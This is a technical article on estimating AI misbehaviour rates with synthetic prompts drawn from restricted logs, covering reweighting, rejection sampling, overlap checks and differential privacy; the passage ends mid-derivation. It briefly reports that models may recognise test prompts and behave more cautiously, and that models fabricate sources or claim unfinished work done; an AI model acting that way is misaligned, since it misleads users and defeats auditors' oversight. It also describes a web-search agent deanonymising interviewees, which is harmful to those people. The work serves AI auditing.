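# Generating red-teaming and audit prompts from private or restricted data using synthetic samples

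## Why audits need prompts that resemble restricted data

An audit of an AI system examines how the system behaves. The developer, a government body, or independent researchers may carry it out. For chatbots and coding assistants, auditors do most of this work by sending prompts to the system and judging its responses. They often want to know how frequently the model will invent a source, or claim to have finished work it never did, once people start using it.

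Sheahan and Carroll (2026), researchers at OpenAI, write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that developers usually cannot share records of real conversations with outsiders, so the most informative evidence about a model often stays with the company that built it. One way around this is to test the model on artificial prompts that resemble the real ones but reveal nothing about the people who wrote them.

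### What keeps the logs closed

Conversation logs contain personal data, so they fall under laws such as the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA. Anthropic tells its users that they may request a copy of their data, object to its processing or ask for its deletion, within limits. The developer has even less control over business customers' data. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* names the commercial customer as the data controller, the party that decides why and how the data is processed, and Anthropic as a processor acting on the customer's behalf. If a bank's staff use the model, an outside auditor would presumably need the bank's agreement to read their conversations.

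Contracts can go further and leave no log at all. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an option under which the company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. The option is meant for customers who handle health data, financial records and confidential business plans. For Anthropic's most capable models, *Covered Models*, a support page current in November 2026, sets a default of at least 30 days' retention followed by automatic deletion, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a planned successor to that option, in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and automated monitoring sends alerts to the customer's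 staff. Many of these customers must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Others are protecting source code, which Factory, a maker of coding agents, counts among its customers' most valuable intellectual property.

User settings and product boundaries remove more data. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a team at OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models. The team excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding product Codex, although one experiment used coding sessions of OpenAI's own employees. Even the developer's researchers therefore studied only part of how people use its models, and the exclusions systematically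 removed much of the work that hospitals, banks and software teams do with them. Synthetic prompts modeled on the remaining logs will have the same gap.

### Definitions

The *deployment distribution*, written P, is the mix of prompts and conversations that a system receives in real use, including how often each kind occurs. If one prompt in a hundred concerns legal research, P gives legal research a probability of 0.01. The *proposal distribution*, written Q, is the mix from which the evaluator draws test prompts. Here, most test prompts are *synthetic prompts*, which a model writes to resemble real ones. A *grader* is a model that labels each response as misbehavior or not.

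Let x be a prompt, together with whatever came before it in the conversation. Let h(x) be the probability that the tested model's response to x earns the label "misbehavior". This is a probability because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one attempt and a good answer on the next. The *failure rate* is the average of h over the deployment distribution, whereas a test measures the average over the proposal distribution:

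$$r_P = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x), \qquad r_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,h(x).$$

These rates are usually small, so it is convenient to give them per 100,000 prompts. Each kind of misbehavior has its own rate and grader instructions. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds for GPT-5.4.

Audits need to be careful about whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's research lab, gives an example from the published documentation of Anthropic's Claude 2. For four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts. Readers can therefore calculate that roughly 1.2% of prompts produced a bad response, but not what share of all responses were bad, which is closer to what users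 experience.

The grader is also part of the definition, because h depends on it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the criterion that evaluators care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a policy, from the imperfect judge used to approximate it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight such judges on the same model outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the measured success rates, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. That experiment covered only two open-weight models and one English prompt set. The problem gets worse as failures get rarer. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable response in a thousand adds about 100 per 100,000 to the measured rate, which is more than three times a true rate of 30 per 100,000.

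### Finding failures and estimating rates

Red-teaming is the search for failures, and any prompt that produces one is useful, even if it is bizarre, hostile or unlike anything a customer would type. A single bad response that the evaluator can reproduce shows that the model is capable of it. According to Kaur, if the search procedure has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has the flaw by about 100. A search that finds nothing barely changes those odds when the failure is rare, because a flawed model would probably have passed too.

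To audit a rate, however, the evaluator needs prompts in the right proportions, or needs to know how far the proportions are off and correct for it. Suppose two models, A and B, sometimes fabricate sources, and do so more often in legal research than elsewhere. Legal research makes up 1% of real use, but the evaluator has filled half the test set with it, knowing that fabrication is more common there.

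| | Share of real use | Share of test set | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 1% | 50% | 2% of the time | 1% of the time |
| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 0.01% of the time | 0.05% of the time |

On the test set, model A fails 1,005 times per 100,000 prompts and model B 525 times. In deployment, model A fails about 30 times per 100,000 and model B about 60. The test set exaggerates both rates and makes model B look safer, although model A is safer in deployment. It still works well for red-teaming because it exposes the weakness in legal research very efficiently.

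Real test sets show the same sensitivity to the choice of prompts. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 3.35% of the base questions and 24.87% of questions rewritten as attacks. The two sets of questions also differ in form, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks. Both figures come from a benchmark designed to test safety, so neither measures how often the model is unsafe in ordinary use.

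Red-teaming began as a qualitative search, but teams increasingly publish an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, and use it to rank systems. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this rate is an estimate, and that its meaning is clear only when its publisher specifies the distribution of harmful requests, the criterion of success and the conditions of attack. The rate also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. If an attack works 1% of the time, an evaluator who tries it 100 times and counts the prompt as broken after any success has a 63% chance of recording it as broken, while a user who sends it once has a 1% chance of success.

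A test with no failures has the same limits. If a model answers all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, without a failure, the standard 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 570 per 100,000. Kaur points out that this bound applies only to Q. Suppose the model fails only on prompts that the test set almost never contains but real users often write, such as long multi-turn conversations. Then r_Q can be close to zero while r_P is close to one. The test result can't rule this out, so the evaluator needs a separate argument that links Q to P.

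Kaur also measured how much benchmark prompts can differ from real queries, by comparing AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 in textual similarity against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. I would not rely heavily on this result, because any set of prompts about one subject will resemble itself more than it resembles general conversation, and a similarity score does not measure how wrong the resulting rate would be. Kaur adds that the real queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still be close to what actual attackers send.

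Real prompts selected for difficulty do not directly show how often a model will misbehave in deployment. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, report results on Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To forecast deployment rates from these results, Williams and colleagues had to fit a curve relating previous models' scores to the rates later observed in production. Outside auditors do not have those production rates. Models can also recognize test prompts as tests and may then behave differently.

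### Why removing names is not enough

Even after names and account numbers are deleted from the logs, the remaining details can still identify people. Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with the participants' consent. The interview script included an assurance that Anthropic would not attribute their answers to them personally. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attack on the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model with web search compared the projects they described with published papers, often found the matching paper, and in some cases could narrow the search to one person. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports a first pass over all 1,250 interviews that produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them, or 9.9%. Further rounds of checking may reject candidates, and people with publications are easier to trace than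 most chatbot users. But the attack takes only a few instructions in plain language, and later attackers will have better models and more data to search.

Rewriting the logs with a language model does not by itself keep their contents private. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that generative models can memorize and reproduce parts of their training data, so a "synthetic" prompt may be a near copy of a real one.

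*Differential privacy* (DP) replaces the judgment about which details are identifying with a limit on influence. Take a randomized procedure M that reads a set of logs and outputs synthetic prompts. Let D and D′ be two sets of logs that are the same except that one of them lacks one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every S,

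$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and smaller values give stronger privacy. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person's conversations are in the logs. Leaving δ aside, the synthetic prompts can raise that belief to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and at most 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and the formula alone rules out very little. Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε under one strong and values under ten reasonable, and they advise setting δ below one divided by the number of people in the data. The argument for accepting larger values of ε is that the inequality covers the worst case, an attacker who already has everyone else's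 data, whereas a real attacker often sees only the released text.

De-identification has no equivalent to the DP limit, which holds whatever the attacker knows or learns later, and still holds after an auditor filters, labels or shares the synthetic prompts.

The protection that differential privacy (DP) provides depends on what counts as one person's data, called the *privacy unit*. If the unit is a single conversation, a user who mentions the same illness in fifty conversations gets much weaker protection than ε suggests. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend treating everything a user contributed as one unit, or using a larger unit. For business logs, even a user-level unit may be too small, because hundreds of employees can paste parts of the same confidential code. Making the company the unit would cover that, but the usual method of private training needs at least tens of thousands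 of units, and few developers will have that many business customers with logs they are allowed to use. Developers also still need permission to process the logs when they use DP, and DP cannot help with conversations they never kept.

Researchers have tried four ways to run an audit when the logs are restricted. The developer can train or steer a text generator under differential privacy and release its output. An evaluator can correct the proportions of a synthetic sample by weighting its prompts or discarding some of them. Outsiders can substitute public data such as WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. Or the developer can replay its own logs through a new model and publish only the resulting rates. The conversations then never leave the company, but outsiders need another way to check the rates.

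## Correcting a synthetic sample by reweighting and rejection sampling

An evaluator who knows how far a test set's proportions differ from those in real use can correct the result with simple arithmetic. In the legal-research example, legal prompts made up half of the test set but only 1% of real use. If the evaluator counts each failure on a legal prompt as 0.02 of a failure and each failure elsewhere as 1.98, Model A's failure rate falls from 1,005 per 100,000 to about 30, which is its rate in deployment.

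These multipliers are called *importance weights*, an idea from survey statistics. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1952 paper for the idea and shows how to estimate the weights for a generative model's output. Its experiments use images and simulated robots. The mathematics is the same for prompts, though the method is harder to use when failures are rare.

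### Importance weights

The importance weight of a prompt x is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the synthetic sample. A weight of 3 means that the prompt is three times as common in real use. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) inside the definition of the failure rate gives

$$r_P = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x) = \mathbb{E}_Q[w(x)\,h(x)],$$

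where E_Q denotes the average over prompts drawn from Q. The same steps work for any quantity f, so E_P[f] = E_Q[wf]. They fail where Q(x) is zero, and Grover and colleagues state the exact requirement: wherever Q(x) is zero, P(x)f(x) must be zero as well. For an audit, this means that the generator has to be able to produce every prompt on which the model would sometimes fail in deployment. It may skip prompts on which the model never fails, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance which ones those are.

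In practice, the evaluator draws n prompts from Q, runs the model once on each, and records a label y, which is 1 for misbehavior and 0 otherwise. There are two common estimators:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,y_i, \qquad \hat r_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

The estimator on the left is correct on average. The one on the right, called *self-normalized*, has a small bias that disappears as n grows. It needs the weights only up to a common factor and never gives a rate above 100%. Grover and colleagues found that it worked best in their experiments.

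However, self-normalizing can hide gaps in the generator's coverage. The average of the true weights over Q is the share of deployment prompts that the generator can produce. If it cannot produce 5% of them, the average weight is 0.95, and an evaluator who knew the exact weights would notice the gap. The self-normalized estimator divides by that 0.95, so it estimates the failure rate on the covered 95% rather than on all deployment prompts.

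Weighting also costs precision, because a few heavily weighted prompts can dominate the sum. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single prompt carries nearly all the weight. Its formula does not include failures.

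### Rejection sampling and resampling

Some auditors need an ordinary set of prompts instead of a weighted one. They may want people to read conversations in realistic proportions, or use software that does not accept weights. *Rejection sampling* produces such a set by discarding some of the prompts that the generator writes too often:

1. Find a number M that is at least as large as the largest weight.
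2. Draw a prompt x from Q.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and keep x if the number is below w(x)/M.
4. Repeat until there are enough prompts.

The chance of drawing a particular prompt and then keeping it is Q(x) · w(x)/M = P(x)/M. Since M is the same for every prompt, the kept prompts follow P. Adding up P(x)/M over all prompts gives 1/M, the share of draws that the evaluator keeps, so if M is 5, the evaluator rejects four out of five synthetic prompts.

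*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) explains why discarding every prompt whose weight falls below a cutoff does not recover P. Prompts that the generator overproduces still occur in real use, and a cutoff would remove all of them, whereas the random rule keeps the right number.

*Resampling by weight* does not require finding M. The evaluator draws a large batch of prompts from Q, then picks from the batch at random, with probabilities proportional to the prompts' weights. Prompts with high weights can appear several times. *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (2021) notes that resampling lets the user choose how many samples to keep, but the samples follow the target distribution only approximately. The approximation improves as the batch grows.

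Rejection sampling discards some prompts, but it can reduce testing because the evaluator can compute the weights before running the model, then run and grade only the kept prompts. This matters when each test is an hour-long coding session. When tests are quick, weighting is usually better because it uses every result.

### A worked example

Suppose most of the prompts a chatbot receives are ordinary questions, some are emotional conversations, and one in a thousand are requests to use an unusual software tool. The generator produces too many emotional prompts and no tool-use prompts.

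| Prompt type | Share of real use | Share of synthetic set | Weight | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 0.01% | 9 |
| Emotional | 9.9% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.5% | 49.5 |
| Rare tool use | 0.1% | 0% | none | 20% | 20 |

The true failure rate is 78.5 per 100,000. The raw rate on the synthetic set is 157, twice as high, because emotional prompts are overrepresented. Reweighting lowers the estimate to about 58.5, which misses a quarter of the failures because the generator never wrote any tool-use prompts. A larger sample would reduce the variation around 58.5 but would not correct this error. Rejection sampling, which keeps all the ordinary prompts and 26% of the emotional ones, gives the same estimate because it cannot add the missing prompts. An otherwise identical model that never failed on tool use would therefore get the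 same score.

The effective sample size does not reveal the problem. It is 84% of the number of prompts, so 100,000 weighted prompts appear to be as informative as 84,000 unweighted ones. It can be even higher when coverage is worse. If the generator wrote only ordinary prompts, all weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be 100%, but the estimate would be 10 per 100,000.

If the generator instead produces the rare tool-use type once in 100,000 prompts, the support problem is formally gone. Each tool-use prompt has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100, so in a sample of 100,000, a single failure on one adds 100 per 100,000 to the estimate. About 82% of the time, the sample will contain no failed tool-use prompt and the estimate will be around 58.5. About 16% of the time, it will contain one and the estimate will be around 158.5. An evaluator has only one such sample, although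 the average over many would be correct.

With one tool-use prompt in the sample, the effective sample size is still 78%, but the estimated failure rate is much less precise than this suggests because the largest weight belongs to the prompt type with the highest failure rate. The estimate's standard error is about 45 per 100,000, roughly what the evaluator would get from 3,900 real prompts.

Rejection sampling works less well with the same 100,000 prompts. M must now be at least 100, so the evaluator keeps about 1% of them. The expected number of failures among the remaining 1,000 is less than one. Resampling by weight could fill a set of 10,000 prompts, but about ten of them would be copies of the same tool-use prompt, which would provide little information about tool use in general. It is better to make the generator write more tool-use prompts and give them smaller weights. The proposals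 aimed at failures, covered in a later section, are based on this idea.

### Estimating weights with a classifier

The example assumed that the evaluator knew the proportions, but nobody can compute P(x) for a particular prompt, because the logs are only a sample of what users write. Q(x) may also be unavailable, for example when a commercial generator does not return probabilities.

Grover and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio without estimating either distribution. The evaluator trains a classifier on n_P real prompts and n_Q synthetic ones. A perfect classifier would give each prompt the following probability of being real:

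$$c(x) = \frac{n_P\,P(x)}{n_P\,P(x) + n_Q\,Q(x)}.$$

Solving for the ratio gives

$$w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \frac{n_Q}{n_P}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

With equal numbers of real and synthetic prompts, a prompt's weight is the odds that it is real. In the example, 100,000 prompts of each kind would include 9,900 real emotional prompts and 30,000 synthetic ones. The classifier should give an emotional prompt a probability of 9,900/39,900, or about 0.248, of being real. The odds are then 0.33, which is the weight in the table.

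Azadi and colleagues had used the same relation the year before to improve images from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). In a GAN, one network generates images while another, the *discriminator*, learns to tell them from real ones, so the discriminator is already close to the classifier that rejection sampling needs. They added a layer to the discriminator, trained that layer on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, and used its output to decide which images to keep. This raised the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, from 62.36 to 76.08. The score is higher when images are recognizable and varied, but it does not measure whether each kind of image occurs at the right rate, as an audit requires.

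### Conditions for a correct estimate

Reweighting gives the right failure rate if the generator covers every kind of prompt on which the model fails, no weight is extremely large, the estimated ratio is accurate, and the model behaves the same way on a given prompt in the test as in deployment.

If the generator cannot produce some kind of prompt, neither more synthetic data nor a better classifier can make up for it. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that the samples that accept-reject methods keep stay within what the generator has learned to produce. In a small experiment, Azadi and colleagues trained GANs on points from 25 clusters. Rejection raised the share of points close to a cluster from 70% to 90%, but the generators reached 24.8 clusters on average with or without it. The same limit applies to resampling training data, as Xu, Fang and colleagues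 (2026) note in *Logics-STEM* about examples that a model gets wrong.

Large weights are common when the data have many dimensions. In Azadi and colleagues' main experiment, 98.9% of generated images initially had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. The researchers added an adjustable constant to the acceptance rule so that more images would pass, but this made the sampling inexact. They also had to estimate M from 10,000 samples and raise it whenever a larger ratio appeared. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) studies how to choose an acceptance rule when the number of draws is limited.

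Long conversations make the problem worse, because the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. If each turn independently has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the effective sample size falls to 80% of the actual size after one turn, 11% after ten, and about 1% after twenty. Grover and colleagues observed a similar effect when they weighted simulated robot movements of 100 steps. For one robot, whose true score was 14,170, weighting improved the estimate from 8,417 to 9,372 but increased its standard error from 28 to 375. For another, whose true score was 36.7, weighting overcorrected the estimate from 100.4 to 25.7.

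Evaluators can reduce large weights by raising all weights to a power below one, which Grover and colleagues call *flattening*. This is risky when failures are rare. In the version of the example with one tool-use prompt per 100,000, taking the square root of every weight reduces the largest from 100 to 10. The self-normalized estimate then converges to about 99 per 100,000 instead of 78.5, because emotional failures get too much weight and tool use contributes only 2 per 100,000 instead of 20.

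The accuracy of the ratio depends on the classifier, and small errors matter most where the weights are largest. With equal numbers of real and synthetic prompts, an estimated probability of 0.99 that a prompt is real gives it a weight of 99, while 0.98 gives it a weight of 49, so an error of one percentage point can halve the contribution of a rare failure. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) criticizes discriminator-based methods for relying heavily on an optimal classifier, which is hard to guarantee.

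Grover and colleagues also say that their method reduces bias without removing it. On one image generator, weighting reduced a standard measure of distance from real images from 20.40 to 17.29, but held-out real images scored 5.20, so about four-fifths of the gap remained. They suggest treating such a gap as a sign that the classifier is too weak or the generator lacks coverage. In another experiment, some reasonable images of handwritten characters received low weights, perhaps because blurry specks gave them away as generated. Synthetic prompts may have similar giveaways. If the generator never makes typing errors, a classifier can use their absence to assign very small weights to most of the synthetic set, even if spelling has no effect on whether the model misbehaves.

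One way around this is to compute weights from a few features z, such as topic, language and length, instead of the full text. The weights become more stable, but the estimate now converges to

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x)\mid z],$$

which is the true rate only if the model fails equally often on real and synthetic prompts with the same features. If synthetic emotional prompts are milder than real ones, getting their share right does not help. In the three-type example, suppose the model fails on 0.25% of synthetic emotional prompts and 0.5% of real ones. The estimate is then about 25 per 100,000 too low, while the weights and the effective sample size stay exactly the same.

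Reweighting corrects how much each prompt counts but doesn't change how the model responds to it. Even with exact weights for the full text, the model can behave differently in a test than in deployment, because it may have different tools or instructions, or may detect that the prompt is synthetic and respond more cautiously.

### Overlap diagnostics

Before relying on a reweighted estimate, an evaluator can check how much the real and synthetic distributions overlap. The most detailed recent guidance comes from market research, where companies use language models to imitate customers. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) train a classifier to separate real customer profiles from synthetic ones, convert its output into weights, and compute the effective sample size as a share of the synthetic panel. They consider the overlap adequate if this share is above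 10%, advise caution between 1% and 10%, and advise abandoning the panel below 1%. In simulations of good, marginal and poor overlap, the share was 88.4%, 4.7% and 0.1%, respectively.

The effective sample size can be misleadingly high when there is almost no overlap, so Tigre and Souto also check a classifier's *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real item higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell real and synthetic items apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. They abandon the panel if the AUC is above 0.95, whatever the effective sample size.

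These thresholds are reasonable for survey averages but too lenient for rare failures. In the three-type example without tool-use prompts, even a perfect classifier would have an AUC of only about 0.60, and the effective sample size is 84%. Both checks pass, although the estimate misses a quarter of the failures. If the generator writes only ordinary prompts, the AUC is 0.55 and the estimate misses 87% of them. Tool-use prompts are too small a share of real use to affect either measure. Someone with access to the logs could instead look for real prompts that the classifier confidently identifies as real, which show where synthetic prompts are scarce or missing. The example would have about 100 such prompts among 100,000.

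Tigre and Souto's data also show that reweighting can fail even when the synthetic and real samples overlap well. They examined answers that Falcon-40B, a language model, gave on behalf of 2,286 participants in a 2016 American election survey. The synthetic respondents had the same demographic profiles as the real ones, and the effective sample size was 95.4% of the nominal size. Yet the model understated Democrats' warmth toward their own party by 18.7 points on a 100-point scale. About 97% of the total error came from different answers by people with the same profile, which reweighting cannot correct. An audit is less exposed to this error because the evaluator observes the tested model's responses directly instead of simulating them. A similar error can still arise if a synthetic prompt has the right topic but differs from real prompts in some other way that affects the model's response.

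The check also depends on the target population. In a second dataset, GPT-4.1-mini imitated 2,058 Americans with matching profiles, so the effective sample size for the whole group was 100%. It dropped to 40.1% when Tigre and Souto changed the target to people with high incomes, and to 20.3% for people aged 18 to 29. A synthetic set that represents all of a chatbot's users may likewise be of limited use for one hospital or one age group.

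*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily classifiers can distinguish real from generated images and text. The audit compares a trained model's behavior on examples from inside and outside its training set to find out whether the model leaks its training data. Generated examples are convenient as the outside group because the model cannot have trained on them. But if they differ from the real examples in other ways, an attack can exploit those differences and make the model appear to leak more than it does.

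The first attempt used images from StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known GAN. The images looked good, but classifiers separated them from real ones with an AUC of about 0.915 to 0.975, which left too little overlap for a useful audit. The researchers then generated 104,000 images with a different kind of model. They grouped the real images of each class into 250 clusters and selected 50,000 generated images to match how often each cluster occurred and the mix of easy and difficult images. The AUC fell to about 0.64 to 0.68. After the correction, between 55% and 70% of the sample remained usable, by a measure related to the effective sample size. Short passages of generated text gave similar results without this selection step, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 and 60% to 70% retained.

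The image result is encouraging for synthetic prompts because it shows that careful selection can correct much of the mismatch. The text result is weaker evidence because the passages were only 64 tokens long (about 50 words) and came from a small model trained to imitate Wikipedia articles. A conversation with many turns contains more clues, and we can learn little from the average AUC about the rare prompts that matter most in an audit.

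Using real data from another source does not guarantee overlap either. Classifiers separated two collections of real emails with an AUC of about 0.98, and Cebere and colleagues could no longer show any leakage after the correction. Even the official training and test sets of a wildlife photo collection, which come from the same cameras, differed enough to reduce the effective sample size to 14%. Emails belong to threads that share names and quotations, so a generator that writes each email separately misses some of these links. The same is true of a user's successive conversations with a chatbot.

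Cebere and colleagues recommend trying several classifiers and checking their *calibration*, meaning whether 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are real. Calibration matters because the weights depend on the predicted probabilities, while AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In their image experiment, calibrating one classifier reduced its average probability error from about 5% to nearly 1% and barely changed its AUC.

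None of these diagnostics can detect the gaps that opt-outs and excluded products leave in the logs, and the weights will reproduce those gaps. Tigre and Souto simulated a comparable problem in surveys, where a person's decision to respond depended on the answer they would have given. They used a more elaborate correction that combined weights with predicted answers, but its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in at most 0.2% of the simulations.

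### Releasing the weights

The classifier has to learn from real prompts, so an outside auditor cannot train it without access to the logs. The developer can train it and publish the weights, but the weights carry information about the logs. For example, if one company's employees often mention the code name of an unannounced product, the classifier may learn that the name is a sign of a real prompt. Anyone who can query the classifier could then try candidate names and see which ones raise the weight. Publishing only the prompts that survive rejection sampling does not fully solve the problem, because the private data determined which ones survived.

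This also conflicts with a sensible recommendation by Cebere and colleagues that auditors release their classifiers so skeptics can try to build better ones. Their experiments used public data, but with restricted logs, the release would need its own privacy protection.

Ghalebikesabi, Wilde and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Statistical Bias within Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, start with synthetic data that already satisfy differential privacy and train a second private model to estimate the weights used to correct them. Both steps use the real data, so their privacy budgets add up. If the generator uses ε = 3 and the weights use ε = 1, the total is ε = 4.

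The simplest version of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' method fits a logistic regression and adds random noise to its coefficients. The required noise increases with the number of features and decreases as the number of real records or ε increases. Because the weight is an exponential function of the coefficients, noise that averages zero still makes the weights too large on average. For a single feature with value 1 and Laplace noise of scale 0.5, the average weight is a third too high. They calculate this factor and divide the weights by it. For data that logistic regression fits poorly, they train a neural network and add noise to the part of each training step that comes from real records.

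With a total budget of ε = 1, private weights usually helped. For one generator trained on measurements of banknotes, weights from a private neural network reduced a standard distance between the synthetic and real data from 0.324 to 0.046. But for the same type of generator trained on housing data, weighting raised the error in the fitted model's coefficients from 0.0011 to between 0.0048 and 0.0088, depending on the method. The researchers suggest that the synthetic data were already close to the real data, so the added noise outweighed the reduction in bias. All these experiments used small tables or images of handwritten digits. The guarantee covered single records, so protecting all of a user's records would take more noise.

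If the generator is a GAN with a private discriminator, the method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues can use the discriminator's output as weights without spending more of the privacy budget. A language model that writes synthetic prompts normally has no discriminator, so the developer has to spend privacy budget on a separate classifier or publish something simpler, such as a private histogram of prompt types from which auditors can compute coarse weights. Differential privacy also limits how much one customer's prompts can influence the classifier. If only a few customers use the rare tool in the example, a private classifier will probably learn little about it, and its weights will be least reliable for the prompts that need the largest correction.

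## Generating prompts from private data under differential privacy

Reweighting and rejection sampling both need a generator that already produces most kinds of prompts that real users write. A general-purpose language model that wasn't trained on a particular company's private logs may miss some of these kinds, so the developer has to let the logs influence the synthetic text. Differential privacy (DP) requires that influence to pass through a random step. The main methods add randomness at different points: when training the generator, counting prompt types, voting on finished texts, or choosing each word.

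### Fine-tuning a generator on user prompts

A developer can take a model trained on public text and continue training it on the logs, which is called *fine-tuning*. In each training step, every example in a large batch produces a gradient, a list of small parameter changes that would make that example more likely. Private training shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients together, and adds Gaussian noise proportional to that length before updating the model. One prompt can therefore shift the model only slightly, and the noise hides shifts of that size. The finished model satisfies DP, so the developer can sample as many prompts from it as needed.

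Ponomareva and colleagues think private fine-tuning produces the best synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power. It requires access to the model's parameters, which rules out models available only through an API. It is also slower than ordinary training and takes more memory, because it limits each example's gradient separately.

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied the method to chatbot prompts. Companies often pay people to read and label user prompts for training, and the researchers wanted to give these workers synthetic prompts instead. An outside auditor would be in a similar position. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as their private data. They kept only the users' messages, removed duplicates and non-English prompts, and trained on 180,000 of the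 roughly 200,000 that remained. The generator was a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, whose original training data predated the conversations and so could not have included them. They fine-tuned it with total privacy budgets of about ε = 3 and ε = 6 and sampled a million prompts from each model. The privacy guarantee applied to each prompt separately rather than to everything a user had written.

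Some technical settings that matter little for training data could bias an audit. Yu and colleagues found that their limit on gradient size strongly affected the length of the synthetic prompts. If a model fails more often on long prompts, this limit would change the measured failure rate. The sampling method matters too. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether to sample from the model's full word probabilities or to use *nucleus sampling*, which drops the least likely words at each step. Nucleus sampling can produce cleaner text, but it gives some prompts a probability of zero, and reweighting cannot recover them.

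### Matching the real mix with a noisy histogram

The noise in private training also changes how often the generator writes each kind of prompt. Yu and colleagues correct this with a second step, which is the closest existing method to reweighting for private prompts:

1. An embedding model turns every real and synthetic prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together.
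2. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the synthetic prompts into 1,000 clusters and finds the center of each.
3. Each real prompt casts one vote for the nearest center.
4. The developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each cluster's votes.
5. Dividing the noisy votes by the number of real prompts gives p_j, the estimated share of real prompts in cluster j. Negative values count as zero.
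6. To build a final set of T prompts, the developer draws T · p_j of them at random from each cluster, without repeats. If a cluster has too few, the generator must write more.

Each real prompt is used only to add one vote to one cluster's total. The 180,000 votes average 180 for each of the 1,000 clusters, so noise of this size distorts a typical cluster's share by about 6%, though it can exceed the true count in a rare one. The developer computes the histogram only once, so it adds little to the privacy budget. The total rose from ε = 5.94 to 5.98 in one case and from 2.86 to 2.91 in the other.

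Suppose the generator wrote m prompts and a share q_j of them fell in cluster j. The chance that a prompt in that cluster survives is

$$\frac{T\,p_j}{m\,q_j} = \frac{T}{m}\cdot\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

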